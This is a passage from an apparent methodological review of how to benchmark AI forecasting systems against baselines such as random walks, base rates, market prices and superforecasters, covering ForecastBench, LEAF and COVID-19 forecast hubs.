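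A drop in the skill score also does not prove that memory was responsible, because a smaller share of the earnings changes may have been predictable in the later period. Suppose that yearly changes in a company's EPS have two independent parts, one predictable and one not, each with a standard deviation of 30 cents. The random walk misses both parts, so its expected squared error is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. A model that predicts the first part perfectly has an error of 0.09 and a skill score of 0.5. In a calmer period, the predictable part has a standard deviation of only 10 cents. The random walk's error falls to 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 while the model's is still 0.09, so the model's skill score drops to 0.1 even though it still predicts the first part perfectly.

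A second forecaster without memory of the outcomes helps to separate these explanations. For earnings, this could be a gradient-boosting model trained only on earlier years. If its skill score against the random walk falls from 0.10 to 0.08 while the language model's falls from 0.20 to 0.04, a harder period is unlikely to be the main reason for the language model's decline. In *Look-Ahead-Bench*, Benhenda (2026) used language models designed to exclude later knowledge for a similar purpose. The investment performance of ordinary models, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek 3.2, got worse after the cutoff, but the specially designed models' performance did not. All the specially designed models came from one vendor, so the result needs repeating with models from others.

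Evaluators can also give the same questions to language models with different cutoffs, so that the difficulty of the period is the same for each. If memory is the cause, each model's lead should drop after its own cutoff. However, newer models are usually more capable, so a newer model's better score on questions from the months between the cutoffs does not prove memory by itself. To rule out missing news as the cause of a drop, evaluators should put the latest published figures in every prompt.

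A model's training cutoff can be uncertain. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo with a cutoff of April 2023, but its later documentation listed December 2023. Leaving out the months between the two dates avoids placing them on the wrong side of the cutoff.

A score that doesn't drop after the cutoff is also only weak evidence against memory. In the study by Gao and colleagues, a one-step difference in the headline ratings was associated with a 0.21-point difference in returns before the cutoff and a 0.44-point difference in 2024, when the model had no memory of the outcomes. Comparing the two periods alone would have missed the look-ahead bias that the recall test suggested. The higher figure for 2024 also shows that the model could extract useful information from news without having seen the results.

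Small samples cause the same problem. Suppose a model predicts the direction of earnings correctly 60% of the time before the cutoff and its true accuracy afterwards is 55%. Even if the earlier figure is exact, detecting that drop 80% of the time takes

n = 7.84 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 0.05² ≈ 780

independent cases after the cutoff. With 100, the standard error is about 5 points, as large as the drop itself. Researchers often report a large test on old data and add a small one after the cutoff as a check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that if the later sample is large enough to be informative, it should be the main test, and if it isn't, it cannot vouch for the old data.

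The safest test is to record forecasts before the outcomes exist, as live forecasting tournaments do. Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, run a real-time test around companies' earnings announcements. AI systems read each announcement and estimate how the share price will react. The baseline is a standard regression on the earnings surprise, the gap between reported and expected earnings. The best systems explained nearly 20% of the variation in returns, compared with 8% for the regression.

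This shows that language models can find information in an announcement that the surprise alone does not capture. It does not test whether they can predict the earnings, which the announcement already reports. An evaluator could test that by collecting EPS forecasts the day before each announcement. More than 2,000 US companies report each quarter, so the sample would grow quickly, although the same economic conditions would affect all the results from a single quarter.

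## What replaces these baselines for questions about world events?

For questions about world events, a forecast that nothing will change replaces last year's earnings, a base rate replaces the ratio-based model, and a crowd's median forecast or a market price replaces the analysts' consensus. These simple forecasts are hard to beat. Murphy's own AI system was the only one of four to beat them significantly overall, and part of its lead came from a statistical rule that doesn't use a language model.

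### The three counterparts

Take the question of whether a prime minister will leave office within the next six months. The forecasts in the table are invented.

| Earnings baseline | Counterpart for events | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's figure | Nothing changes | No |
| Ratio-based model | Base rate of similar cases, or a regression on features of the case | 11% |
| Analysts' consensus | Crowd median or market price | 18% |

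"Nothing changes" is not yet a probability. If it means 0%, it earns the worst possible Brier score, 1, whenever something does change. Suppose that 2% of prime ministers in similar countries leave office in a typical month. The chance of a departure within six months is then

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%

The "nothing changes" forecast is now a base rate, so the first two baselines are harder to tell apart for events than for earnings.

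A regression can adjust the base rate to the case. Ou and Penman's logit turned accounting ratios into a probability that earnings would rise, and a similar logit could use the size of the government's majority and the time until the next election to estimate the chance that a prime minister falls. But few prime ministers fall, whereas thousands of companies report earnings every year, and weights estimated from a few dozen cases can easily add more error than they remove.

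The market price comes from a contract that pays one dollar if the prime minister leaves. If the contract costs 18 cents, the market's forecast is about 18%. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% expects to gain 12 cents on each contract, and buying them pushes the price up. Prices in busy markets therefore change quickly after news, while a crowd median can contain old forecasts, as the analysts' consensus does. Many questions have neither a market nor a crowd, so an evaluator has to use base rates for them.

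### How a random walk becomes a probability

Many questions about events depend on a number, such as whether a share price will be higher next month. The random walk forecast for the price is today's price, but the forecaster has to give a probability, which also depends on how much the price tends to move.

Suppose that the logarithm of the price changes by independent, normally distributed steps. Let μ be the yearly log drift (the average yearly change in the logarithm), σ the yearly volatility (the standard deviation of that change) and h the horizon in years. The chance that the price ends up above k times today's price is

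Φ((μh − ln k) / (σ√h))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If the question is only whether the price will be higher, k is 1 and the formula becomes Φ(μ√h / σ). The table uses a drift of 7% and a volatility of 20%, which are plausible for a broad share index.

| Horizon | Chance of a higher price | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 52% | 0.250 |
| One month | 54% | 0.248 |
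| Three months | 57% | 0.245 |
| One year | 64% | 0.231 |
| Ten years | 87% | 0.116 |

Over a month, the drift hardly matters, and the forecast is barely better than a constant 50%. Over ten years, a forecaster who knows only that shares tend to rise can expect a Brier score of 0.116, provided the drift continues. An evaluator who compared a language model with a constant 50% at that horizon would mistake this common knowledge for skill. Single companies' shares are more volatile than an index, so their probability of rising is closer to 50%. With a volatility of 40%, the probability of a rise over one month is 52%.

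For questions with a distant threshold, volatility matters more than drift. With no drift and a volatility of 20%, a price has a standard deviation of about 10% over three months. A 20% rise is a logarithmic change of 0.182, or 1.82 standard deviations, so its chance is about 3%. Adding the 7% drift raises this to 5%, while doubling the volatility instead raises it to 18%. Real prices also make extreme moves more often than a normal distribution implies, so the formula probably underestimates the chances for very distant thresholds.

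The wording of the question also matters, because some prediction markets ask whether a price will *reach* a level at any time before a deadline. For a random walk without drift, the chance of touching a level is about twice the chance of ending above it, because a price that has just touched the level is equally likely to finish above or below it. For such a question, the 3% becomes about 7%.

### ForecastBench's two kinds of question

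*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events, none of which had a known answer when forecasters submitted their forecasts. By 2026 the benchmark was releasing about 500 questions every two weeks, split evenly between the two kinds.

Market questions come from the prediction markets Polymarket and Manifold and from two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Each question comes with a crowd forecast or a market price. Software generates the dataset questions by filling in a template with data series, and these questions have no market price. They cover share prices, US economic statistics, temperatures at French weather stations, armed conflict, and facts listed on Wikipedia, such as chess rankings. Most ask whether a number will be higher on a later date than on the day of the forecast.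 A single question can cover up to eight dates, from one week to ten years ahead.

The overall score gives market questions and dataset questions equal weight, as *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes. In Murphy's sample, 200 market questions had produced 200 outcomes and 200 dataset questions had produced 591, so each market outcome counted about three times as much as each dataset outcome.

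The last value is easy to get wrong on dataset questions. The question text gives a value from about ten days before the forecast date, but the outcome depends on the value on the forecast date. For Mont-de-Marsan, the text gave a temperature of 14.4°C, but the threshold was 11.7°C. A forecaster who used the older figure would have underestimated the chance of a warmer day.

Base rates also vary enormously within a single source. Murphy's sample included 40 questions from Wikipedia:

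- Twenty asked whether a vaccine for some disease would exist within a few months, and none resolved yes.
- Ten asked whether a chess player's rating would rise by at least 1%, and none resolved yes.
- Five asked whether a player's ranking would be as high or higher, and four resolved yes.
- Five asked whether a swimmer would still hold a world record, and all resolved yes.

Of the 40 questions, 9 resolved yes. Counting one outcome per question, a constant forecast of 22.5% would get a Brier score of 0.174, while using a separate base rate for each question type would lower it to 0.02. On the Brier Index, these scores are 58 and 86. The base rates come from the outcomes themselves, but anyone could have guessed that new vaccines are rare and that swimming records usually survive a few months. A language model that scored 80 on the index would look impressive compared with the constant forecast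 but poor compared with the separate base rates.

A few conflict questions are even easier. One was whether Finland's deaths from conflict in a month would be more than ten times the sum of its recent monthly average and one. No question of this type in the sample resolved yes, so a forecaster who answered 0% to all of them would get a perfect score without following any news.

### A baseline with no language model

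Murphy's baseline used the market price for market questions and the base rate of the question type for dataset questions. On 400 question and forecast-date pairs from October and November 2025, it scored 81.5 on the Brier Index for market questions and 58.3 for dataset questions, for an average of 69.9.

The table shows how far four AI systems were above or below that baseline on the questions each had answered. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Cassi, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B were among the leaders on ForecastBench in April 2026. Murphy's own system has Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, search the web repeatedly, and averages five attempts.

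| System | Question sets | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy's system | Both | +2.3 | +4.5* | +3.4* |
| Cassi | Both | +0.5 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | First | −1.9 | +4.7* | +1.4 |
| Foresight-32B | Second | −0.6 | −2.3 | −1.5 |

All four systems had the market price in their instructions, so they could have matched the baseline on market questions by copying it. Grok and Foresight scored slightly below the baseline, though neither difference was significant. Murphy's system beat it by 2.3 points overall, trailing by 0.1 on the first set and leading by 5.1 on the second. With 100 market questions in each set, even the 5.1-point lead was not significant.

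The price is a strong baseline here because it contains far more information than the base rate. About 12% of the market questions resolved yes, so always forecasting 12% would have had a Brier score of about 0.106. The price scored 0.034, a skill score of 0.68 against the base rate.

The strength of the market price as a baseline depends on which questions the evaluator selects. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) left out markets priced below 10% or above 90%, to keep only questions that were still uncertain. On the 144 questions that could be scored, the initial market price had a Brier score of 0.215, not much better than the 0.250 from always forecasting 50%.

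The only significant gains in Murphy's comparison were on dataset questions, where the baseline was much weaker. For share prices, the baseline always forecast a 58% chance of a rise, but only about a third of the share questions in the sample resolved yes. That gives it a Brier score of about 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. None of the systems did noticeably better than chance on the share questions, as expected if prices are close to a random walk.

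Temperature offered more room for improvement, since October in France is usually warmer than January. Murphy's system answered these questions with a simple rule and did not use its language model at all. The rule collects past temperatures from within ten days of the target date in each earlier year, about 270 in all, and counts how many exceeded today's:

Forecast = (warmer days + 1) / (all days + 2)

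If 27 of 270 past January days were warmer than today, the forecast for a date in January is 28/272, or about 10%. This rule resembles the seasonal random walk for quarterly earnings. On its own, it scored 59.1 on the temperature questions, while Cassi scored 51.0 and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50.

Adding this rule to the baseline would probably have removed a good part of Murphy's lead. Temperature questions produced about a fifth of the dataset outcomes. If the baseline did about as well as a coin flip on them, the rule would have raised the baseline's dataset score from 58.3 to roughly 60.3 and its overall score by about one point, reducing Murphy's lead from 3.4 points to about 2.4. Using the rule is real forecasting skill, but it is weak evidence of what language models can do.

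The market half of the baseline was also at a disadvantage, because it used the price that ForecastBench recorded when it created the question. For share questions, that was typically about ten days before the forecast date. Murphy's system could look up later prices on Polymarket and Manifold and search for later news. Murphy found no clear benefit from the price history, but the comparison would be fairer if the baseline used the price on the day of the forecast.

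On the other hand, the baseline may have been slightly too hard to beat. Murphy writes that its base rates use only data from before each question, but according to the caption of the table that lists them, they come from all ForecastBench questions. If the caption is right, the baseline used a little information that wasn't available when the questions were asked.

Murphy's ranking of the four systems is out of date, because newer systems have appeared, including the one in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), and today's language models are stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the baseline needs no language model and costs almost nothing to run, so an evaluator can rerun it on any new set of questions.

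### Time-series models and the last value

For questions with numerical answers, a baseline can also be a forecasting model that uses only past values. Xu and colleagues point out that Box-Jenkins models remain strong and take little compute. They also note that combinations of methods did well in M4, a large forecasting competition, and that the leading entries in its successor, M5, relied heavily on boosted trees. A newer option is the time-series foundation model, a neural network trained on a very large number of data series so that it can forecast a new one without further training.

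*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with two such networks, TimesFM 3.0 and Chronos-2, and with two naive baselines. The forecasters saw 14 days of data and predicted the next three or seven days. The language models made each forecast twice, once with the numbers alone and once with recent news added. The table gives average errors for the three-day forecasts, as percentages of the actual price for prices and in standardized units for hourly weather and electricity use.

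| Forecaster | Share prices | Commodity prices | Weather | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 2.54 | 2.54 | 0.848 | 0.613 |
| Historical mean | 4.87 | 4.33 | 0.877 | 0.645 |
| TimesFM 3.0 | 2.91 | 2.84 | 0.699 | 0.491 |
| Chronos-2 | 2.69 | 2.73 | 0.693 | 0.474 |
| Best language model, numbers only | 2.68 | 2.65 | 0.801 | 0.484 |
| Best language model, with news | 2.61 | 2.62 | 0.639 | 0.423 |

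The last value predicted prices better than every other method, even though the table shows whichever language model did best. The seven-day results were similar. Tan and colleagues conclude that forecasting exact market prices is inherently infeasible. A test of five language models over a week can't establish that, but the conclusion fits the idea that prices already reflect most public news.

The last value was a weak baseline for weather and electricity. For hourly data it repeats the latest 24 hours, which captures the daily cycle but misses an approaching cold front. Both time-series networks had errors about 20% smaller. A language model that beat only the last value on electricity would therefore have done no more than a network can do without news. Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, beat the networks on both series once it had the news.

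Some of the weather news, however, consisted of official forecasts from the US National Weather Service and its Climate Prediction Center. These forecasts are the equivalent of the analysts' consensus, but *LEAF* does not include them as a baseline. Claude's lead over the networks may therefore come from reading professional forecasts and converting them into hourly figures, which is useful but different from forecasting the weather.

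*LEAF* also tested whether models could predict if share prices would rise, fall or stay about the same. When given news, most models were right 37–46% of the time for large companies over one or two days. Tan and colleagues compare these results with random guessing, which is right a third of the time. But in their breakdown of outcomes for large companies, 42% were falls of more than half a percent. If the test had the same breakdown, always predicting a fall would have done about as well as a typical model.

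The event questions in *LEAF* have no market price or base rate to compare with, and their scoring makes a baseline hard to add. The prompt asked each model for the probability of the outcome that later occurred, so a forecaster who always answered 100% would get a perfect Brier score of zero without knowing anything. One who always answered 50% would score 0.25, and no language model did better than that until the last fifth of the time before the outcome. In a five-candidate race, a sensible uninformed forecast would be 20%, which scores 0.64, so the models may have been better than the 50% comparison suggests. Asking for a probability for every candidate would have avoided the problem.

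### Predicting AI training runs

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much the last value's strength as a baseline depends on the shape of the series. The study asked 11 language models to predict how the training of other language models would go. The forecasters saw the first 20% of a training run, along with its settings, a description and some of its code, and predicted the rest of the curve. The skill scores in the table use the last observed value as the baseline.

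| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, where a model first learns from large amounts of text | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs that individual users had posted online | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The curve-fitting method in all four rows is LC-PFN, a small neural network built to extend learning curves. It sees only the numbers.

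In pretraining and fine-tuning, the curve measures the model's error, which usually falls smoothly. Repeating the last value is a poor forecast because it ignores this trend. Against that baseline, the best language model has a skill score of 0.70, but LC-PFN gets 0.66 without any text about the experiment. The language model's error is 30% of the baseline's and LC-PFN's is 34%, so the language model's skill score against LC-PFN is only about 0.12.

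Rewards in reinforcement learning are much noisier, so the last value is harder to beat. LC-PFN reduced the last value's error by 13%, and Claude Opus 5 reduced it by 43%. When Zhao and colleagues removed the description and the code, Claude's skill score fell to 0.33, which eliminated roughly a third of its lead over LC-PFN. On these runs, comparing Claude with the last value gives a fairly good idea of what the language model contributed.

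Two trained predictors show what a regression on features can achieve. One, NCPL, learned from past runs and their settings. It scored 0.43 on pretraining and −0.04 on fine-tuning, where it did slightly worse than repeating the last value. In a separate test, it scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same series of experiments, and 0.28 without them. The choice of similar cases matters here for the same reason as for the Wikipedia questions, and an evaluator should say how similar the past cases were.

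Past cases also helped the language models. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the complete curves of three related runs, and its error on a set of pretraining and fine-tuning runs fell by 39%. They then gave the same three curves, along with the settings of the runs, to FT-PFN, another curve-fitting network. FT-PFN scored 0.82, against 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This much smaller network could use the same examples equally well, and without that comparison the improvement might have looked like evidence of the language model's understanding.

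The last value again scored better than the forecasters when they predicted how much progress an AI research agent would make. Such an agent tries to improve a program or a model, and its best score so far stays flat for long stretches before jumping. On single runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill score of −0.11, Claude Opus 5 −0.05 and LC-PFN −0.08, because the models kept predicting improvements that didn't happen. None of these scores was statistically distinguishable from zero.

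Predicting the median result of several agents on the same task was easier. Both language models scored about 0.33, as did a baseline that used only the ranked scores of the agents so far. The language models were better at ordering tasks by how much improvement was still to come, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 compared with 0.54 for the best baseline. A lab allocating computing time might care more about that ordering than about the errors.

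### Forecasting COVID-19

Disease forecasters have used both a last-value baseline and a consensus for years. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups. Its baseline predicted that deaths in each coming week would equal those in the latest week, with a range based on past weekly changes, both upward and downward. If deaths were 1,000 a week and typically changed by 100 each week, the forecast for four weeks ahead would still be 1,000, with a typical error of about 200. The error doubles over four weeks because the errors of a random walk grow with the square root of time.

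The Hub also combined the groups' forecasts into an ensemble, which for most of the period was their median. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that the ensemble gave the most consistently accurate forecasts of deaths. Only two thirds of the 27 individual models the paper evaluated were more accurate than the baseline, even though specialists had built them all with far more information than last week's count.

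Forecasts of new cases were less reliable. Lopez and colleagues (2024) found in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* that most models beat a naive baseline but did worst when cases were changing rapidly. During the growth phases of three large waves, the ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half. An average over the whole pandemic can hide this, so an evaluator should also compare models with the last-value baseline separately for periods of growth and decline.

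AI developers have since tried to beat the ensemble. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Google researchers used a language model to write forecasting programs, test them and revise the most promising. Fourteen of the resulting models predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions more accurately than the official ensemble did. The ensemble is much harder to beat than last week's figure, and the language model did not have to make the forecasts itself. But the researchers compared the models with the ensemble on past data, while the groups behind the ensemble had to forecast before the outcomes existed. The system had also tried many programs, which makes it easier for some to win by luck. Submitting the same 14 models before a new season begins would remove both doubts.

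## Do AI forecasters beat the market price or the best human forecasters?

The best AI forecasters now seem to be about as accurate as the best human ones, although the tests have been too small to rule out a sizeable gap either way. There is less evidence that they beat the market price. On ForecastBench, where entrants see a price with each market question, three quarters of leaderboard entries scored no better than they would have by copying it.

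An AI can match expert forecasters without improving on the market price. If both just repeat the price, their forecasts match but add no information to it.

### Parity with superforecasters

Superforecasters are people selected for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who coined the term, is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that superforecasters had an overall Brier Index of 68.9, compared with 68.8 for the best AI systems, an average of 62.8 for ordinary people, and just over 61 for language models without special tuning.

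The leading system came from a company called Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

The institute's p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.15 and 0.16 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is statistically significant, but the test could easily have missed a real difference.

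For market questions, the size of the gap that the test could miss can be estimated from Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's published data. Its confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 0.0086 in Brier score for the superforecasters and 0.0089 for Cassi. The two answered different questions, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.0086² + 0.0089²) ≈ 0.012

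The gap would have to be about 2.8 times as large, or 0.035, for an 80% chance of detecting it. That is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market price.

The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with a lead for the AI systems. Parity also came earlier than the institute had expected. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues extended the trend in scores and projected parity in May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028.

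### Objections to the human benchmark

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied in *Not So Fast* (July 2026) that the AI systems were being compared with human forecasts made two years earlier. Those forecasts come from a single day, July 21, 2024, when 39 superforecasters took part. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for question difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

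By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. The overall score gives the two kinds equal weight, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset question. A few surprising outcomes among the 57 could therefore have noticeably changed the superforecasters' overall score.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better than individuals. In an earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026), it said that each question had about eight forecasters on average, while even its basic service uses at least 16. These are good reasons to think superforecasters can do better than the benchmark suggests. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the institute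 could test it in its planned new round by letting some superforecasters work in teams.

A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained, conversely, that the comparison is unfair to AI because it sets one language model against the median forecast of a group of people. That median is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. The complaint applies less to Cassi, which itself combines several models.

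The institute and Good Judgment also disagree about market questions. The institute considers them a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events. Good Judgment points out that they include the question of whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can mostly answer from climate data. A lead on market questions is therefore weaker evidence of judgment than the institute suggests.

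The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but its results do not seem to be out yet. On November 19, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July result as evidence of parity. Alexander had talked to people at the institute beforehand.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI bots during the same season. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus forms a team of the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through lucky answers to the shared questions. It then compares the two teams' combined forecasts, using each team's median for yes/no questions.

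On a yes/no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

A score of −20 means the bots gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did. Zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
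| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the latest season, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The last interval in the table is calculated from that p-value. The summer difference is closer to zero than the spring difference, but its interval is wider, and either team could be several points better.

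Metaculus's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) reports the spring comparison, in which professionals and bots answered the same 99 questions. The professionals did better on 64% of them, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots trailed by 2.5 points on yes/no questions and led by 3.5 on numerical ones, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

The near-tie is between ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. Individual bots do less well than that team, and a typical bot does much worse. In spring, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, and in summer four did. Adding weaker bots lowered the team's score in summer, from −0.26 for the team of ten to −12.08 for a team of all 274 bots.

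In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that professionals had won every competition "by a large margin". The spring results, published in September, no longer fit that pattern. They are better evidence for parity than ForecastBench's comparison because they required no adjustment for differences between questions.

Rankings from the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter, are harder to interpret. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20 a bot was leading the summer cup and AI forecasters held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, which builds such bots. But a cup has only about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) notes that only two of the ten best humans from the spring cup were in the top ten partway through the summer one. Preseen's bot had fallen from third place to about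 fortieth.

A bot's rank also depends on who else is counted. One of Metaculus's own bots, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd in the spring cup. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, that put it in the top 3% of 1,130 participants, but in the lower half of the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

### What copying the price would score

An entrant can score well on market questions just by using the market price. The institute has reported that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

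Dominus worked out what pure copying would earn. For each market question, ForecastBench subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Averaging the results gives the forecaster's adjusted error:

Adjusted error = forecaster's Brier score − due-date price's Brier score

A negative number means that the forecaster was closer than the price. To put the result on the familiar scale, the benchmark adds back C, the due-date price's average Brier score over all market questions:

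Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted error + C))

On August 11, 2026, C was 0.076935. A forecaster who submitted the due-date price would have an adjusted error of zero and an index of 72.26. But the price in the question is ten days older, and therefore a little less accurate. On 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both prices, the older one had a Brier score of 0.084268 and the newer one 0.076674. Copying the older price therefore adds 0.007594 to the error:

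100 × (1 − √(0.076935 + 0.007594)) = 70.93

The table compares this score with others on market questions. The skill scores are calculated from the index, using the price in the question as the baseline.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Skill score against the price shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.35 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 | 0.29 |
| Due-date price | 72.3 | 0.09 |
| Price shown in the question | 70.9 | 0 |
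| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 | −0.20 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 | −1.78 |

The last two rows come from models that the institute runs itself, with simple prompts and without the tools that outside entrants may use. The models answer the same questions with and without the market price. Without it, they did barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. Seeing the price improved 29 of 30 runs, by a median of 15.7 points. The models would still have done better by submitting the price unchanged, though a score of 68.1 would look respectable without that comparison.

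Dominus writes under a pseudonym, so the calculation needs checking, but it agrees with the other evidence. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* confirms that entrants to the main leaderboard receive a market forecast. It describes this forecast as current, but Murphy also found that the recorded prices were about ten days old. The superforecasters' Brier score on their 57 market questions was 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the due-date price. The formula converts the difference, −0.0173, to an index of 75.58, which matches the published leaderboard score of 75.6.

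The formula also explains why the superforecasters' index on the leaderboard fell between April and August 2026. In April, Good Judgment reported that they led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August their index had dropped to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. C had risen by 37% because the newer questions were harder for the market, so the same adjusted error produced a lower index.

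The AI systems did improve, though. In April, submitting the due-date price would have scored 76.3, slightly more than the best AI. In August, Cassi's system beat the due-date price by more than four points.

### Has anyone beaten the price?

Dominus tested 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. After correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price and none was significantly more accurate.

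The correction, Benjamini–Hochberg, is set here to limit false positives to an expected 5% of the results it declares significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with k × 0.05 / 527. Among entries that did better than the price, Cassi had the smallest p-value, 0.004, but its threshold was about 0.0001. The superforecasters' p-value was 0.017, but their threshold was about 0.0002.

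Dominus applied the correction separately to the tests for beating the price and the tests for doing worse. If the tests had been pooled, the hundreds of entries that were clearly worse than the price would have raised the threshold to about 0.04, and both Cassi and the superforecasters would have passed. But about 22 of the 444 significant results could then be expected to be false, and these two could easily be among them. Testing the directions separately is therefore better for finding out whether any entry beats the price.

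The adjusted error compares the 442 entries with the due-date price, which Dominus mistakenly describes as the price they were shown. The due-date price is newer and more accurate. Against the price they were shown, fewer than 442 would probably have been significantly worse, and Cassi's lead would be about 0.030 instead of 0.022.

Without any correction, the 95% interval for Cassi's lead over the due-date price is 0.0055 to 0.0403, and the interval for the superforecasters' lead of 0.0173 is 0.0016 to 0.0354. Neither includes zero. Dominus argues that these two tests need no correction because other people had singled out both forecasters weeks earlier. The institute named Cassi in July, and Good Judgment named the superforecasters in its reply.

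That argument works better for the superforecasters. They were the benchmark's human comparison from the start, so nobody picked them from hundreds of entries for their good results. But the institute named Cassi because it led the leaderboard, which was based partly on the same questions that Dominus used for the test. Of the 527 entries, 437 did significantly worse than the price even before correction. If none of the other 90 had any real advantage, about two would still appear significantly better by luck, and two did. An earlier Cassi system was only half an index point ahead of the price in Murphy's comparison. Cassi's forecasts since July, on questions that were still unscored at the time, would give a cleaner test.

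An entry that scores worse than the price may still add information to it, as Alur and colleagues found with their AI system. Suppose the price is 50%, the true chance is 60%, and a model that has seen the price says 75%. The model's expected Brier score is worse than the price's by 0.15² − 0.10² = 0.0125. But it moved in the right direction, and the average of the two forecasts, 62.5%, is better than either. Dominus tested only accuracy, but an encompassing regression on the same data could show whether any of the 442 losing entries add information to the price.

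The price leaves little room for improvement on many of these questions. It was within five percentage points of 0 or 100% on about half of them. If the price is 3% and the true chance is 1%, even a forecaster who gives the true chance would improve on the price's expected Brier score by only 0.0004. The average entry did best relative to the price where the price was closest to 50%, so an evaluator testing whether anyone can beat the price should include more questions priced near 50%.

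### Which price is the fair one?

Market prices continue to reflect new information after a forecaster has made a forecast, so later prices are harder to beat. In the ten days between ForecastBench's two prices, the market's Brier score improved by about 9%.

The price in the question is the right baseline for testing whether an entrant did better than repeating its prompt. However, a system that searches the web on the due date, as Murphy's did, has ten more days of news than that price reflects. It could also look up the current price and submit it, which would raise its index from 70.9 to 72.3 without any forecasting. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 35 scored between those two values.

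The due-date price is therefore a fairer baseline for systems with web access. The institute gave Dominus the same reason for using it on the main leaderboard. Cassi beats the price in the question by about 0.030, but its lead over the due-date price is roughly a quarter smaller.

A language model without web access has no information from after its knowledge cutoff, which may be more than a year before a question resolves. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 such models on 208 resolved questions from the play-money market Manifold. The models' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, compared with 0.098 for the closing price. Because the closing price reflects news from after the models' cutoffs, Douven also compared each model with the last market price before its cutoff. The models' Brier scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's.

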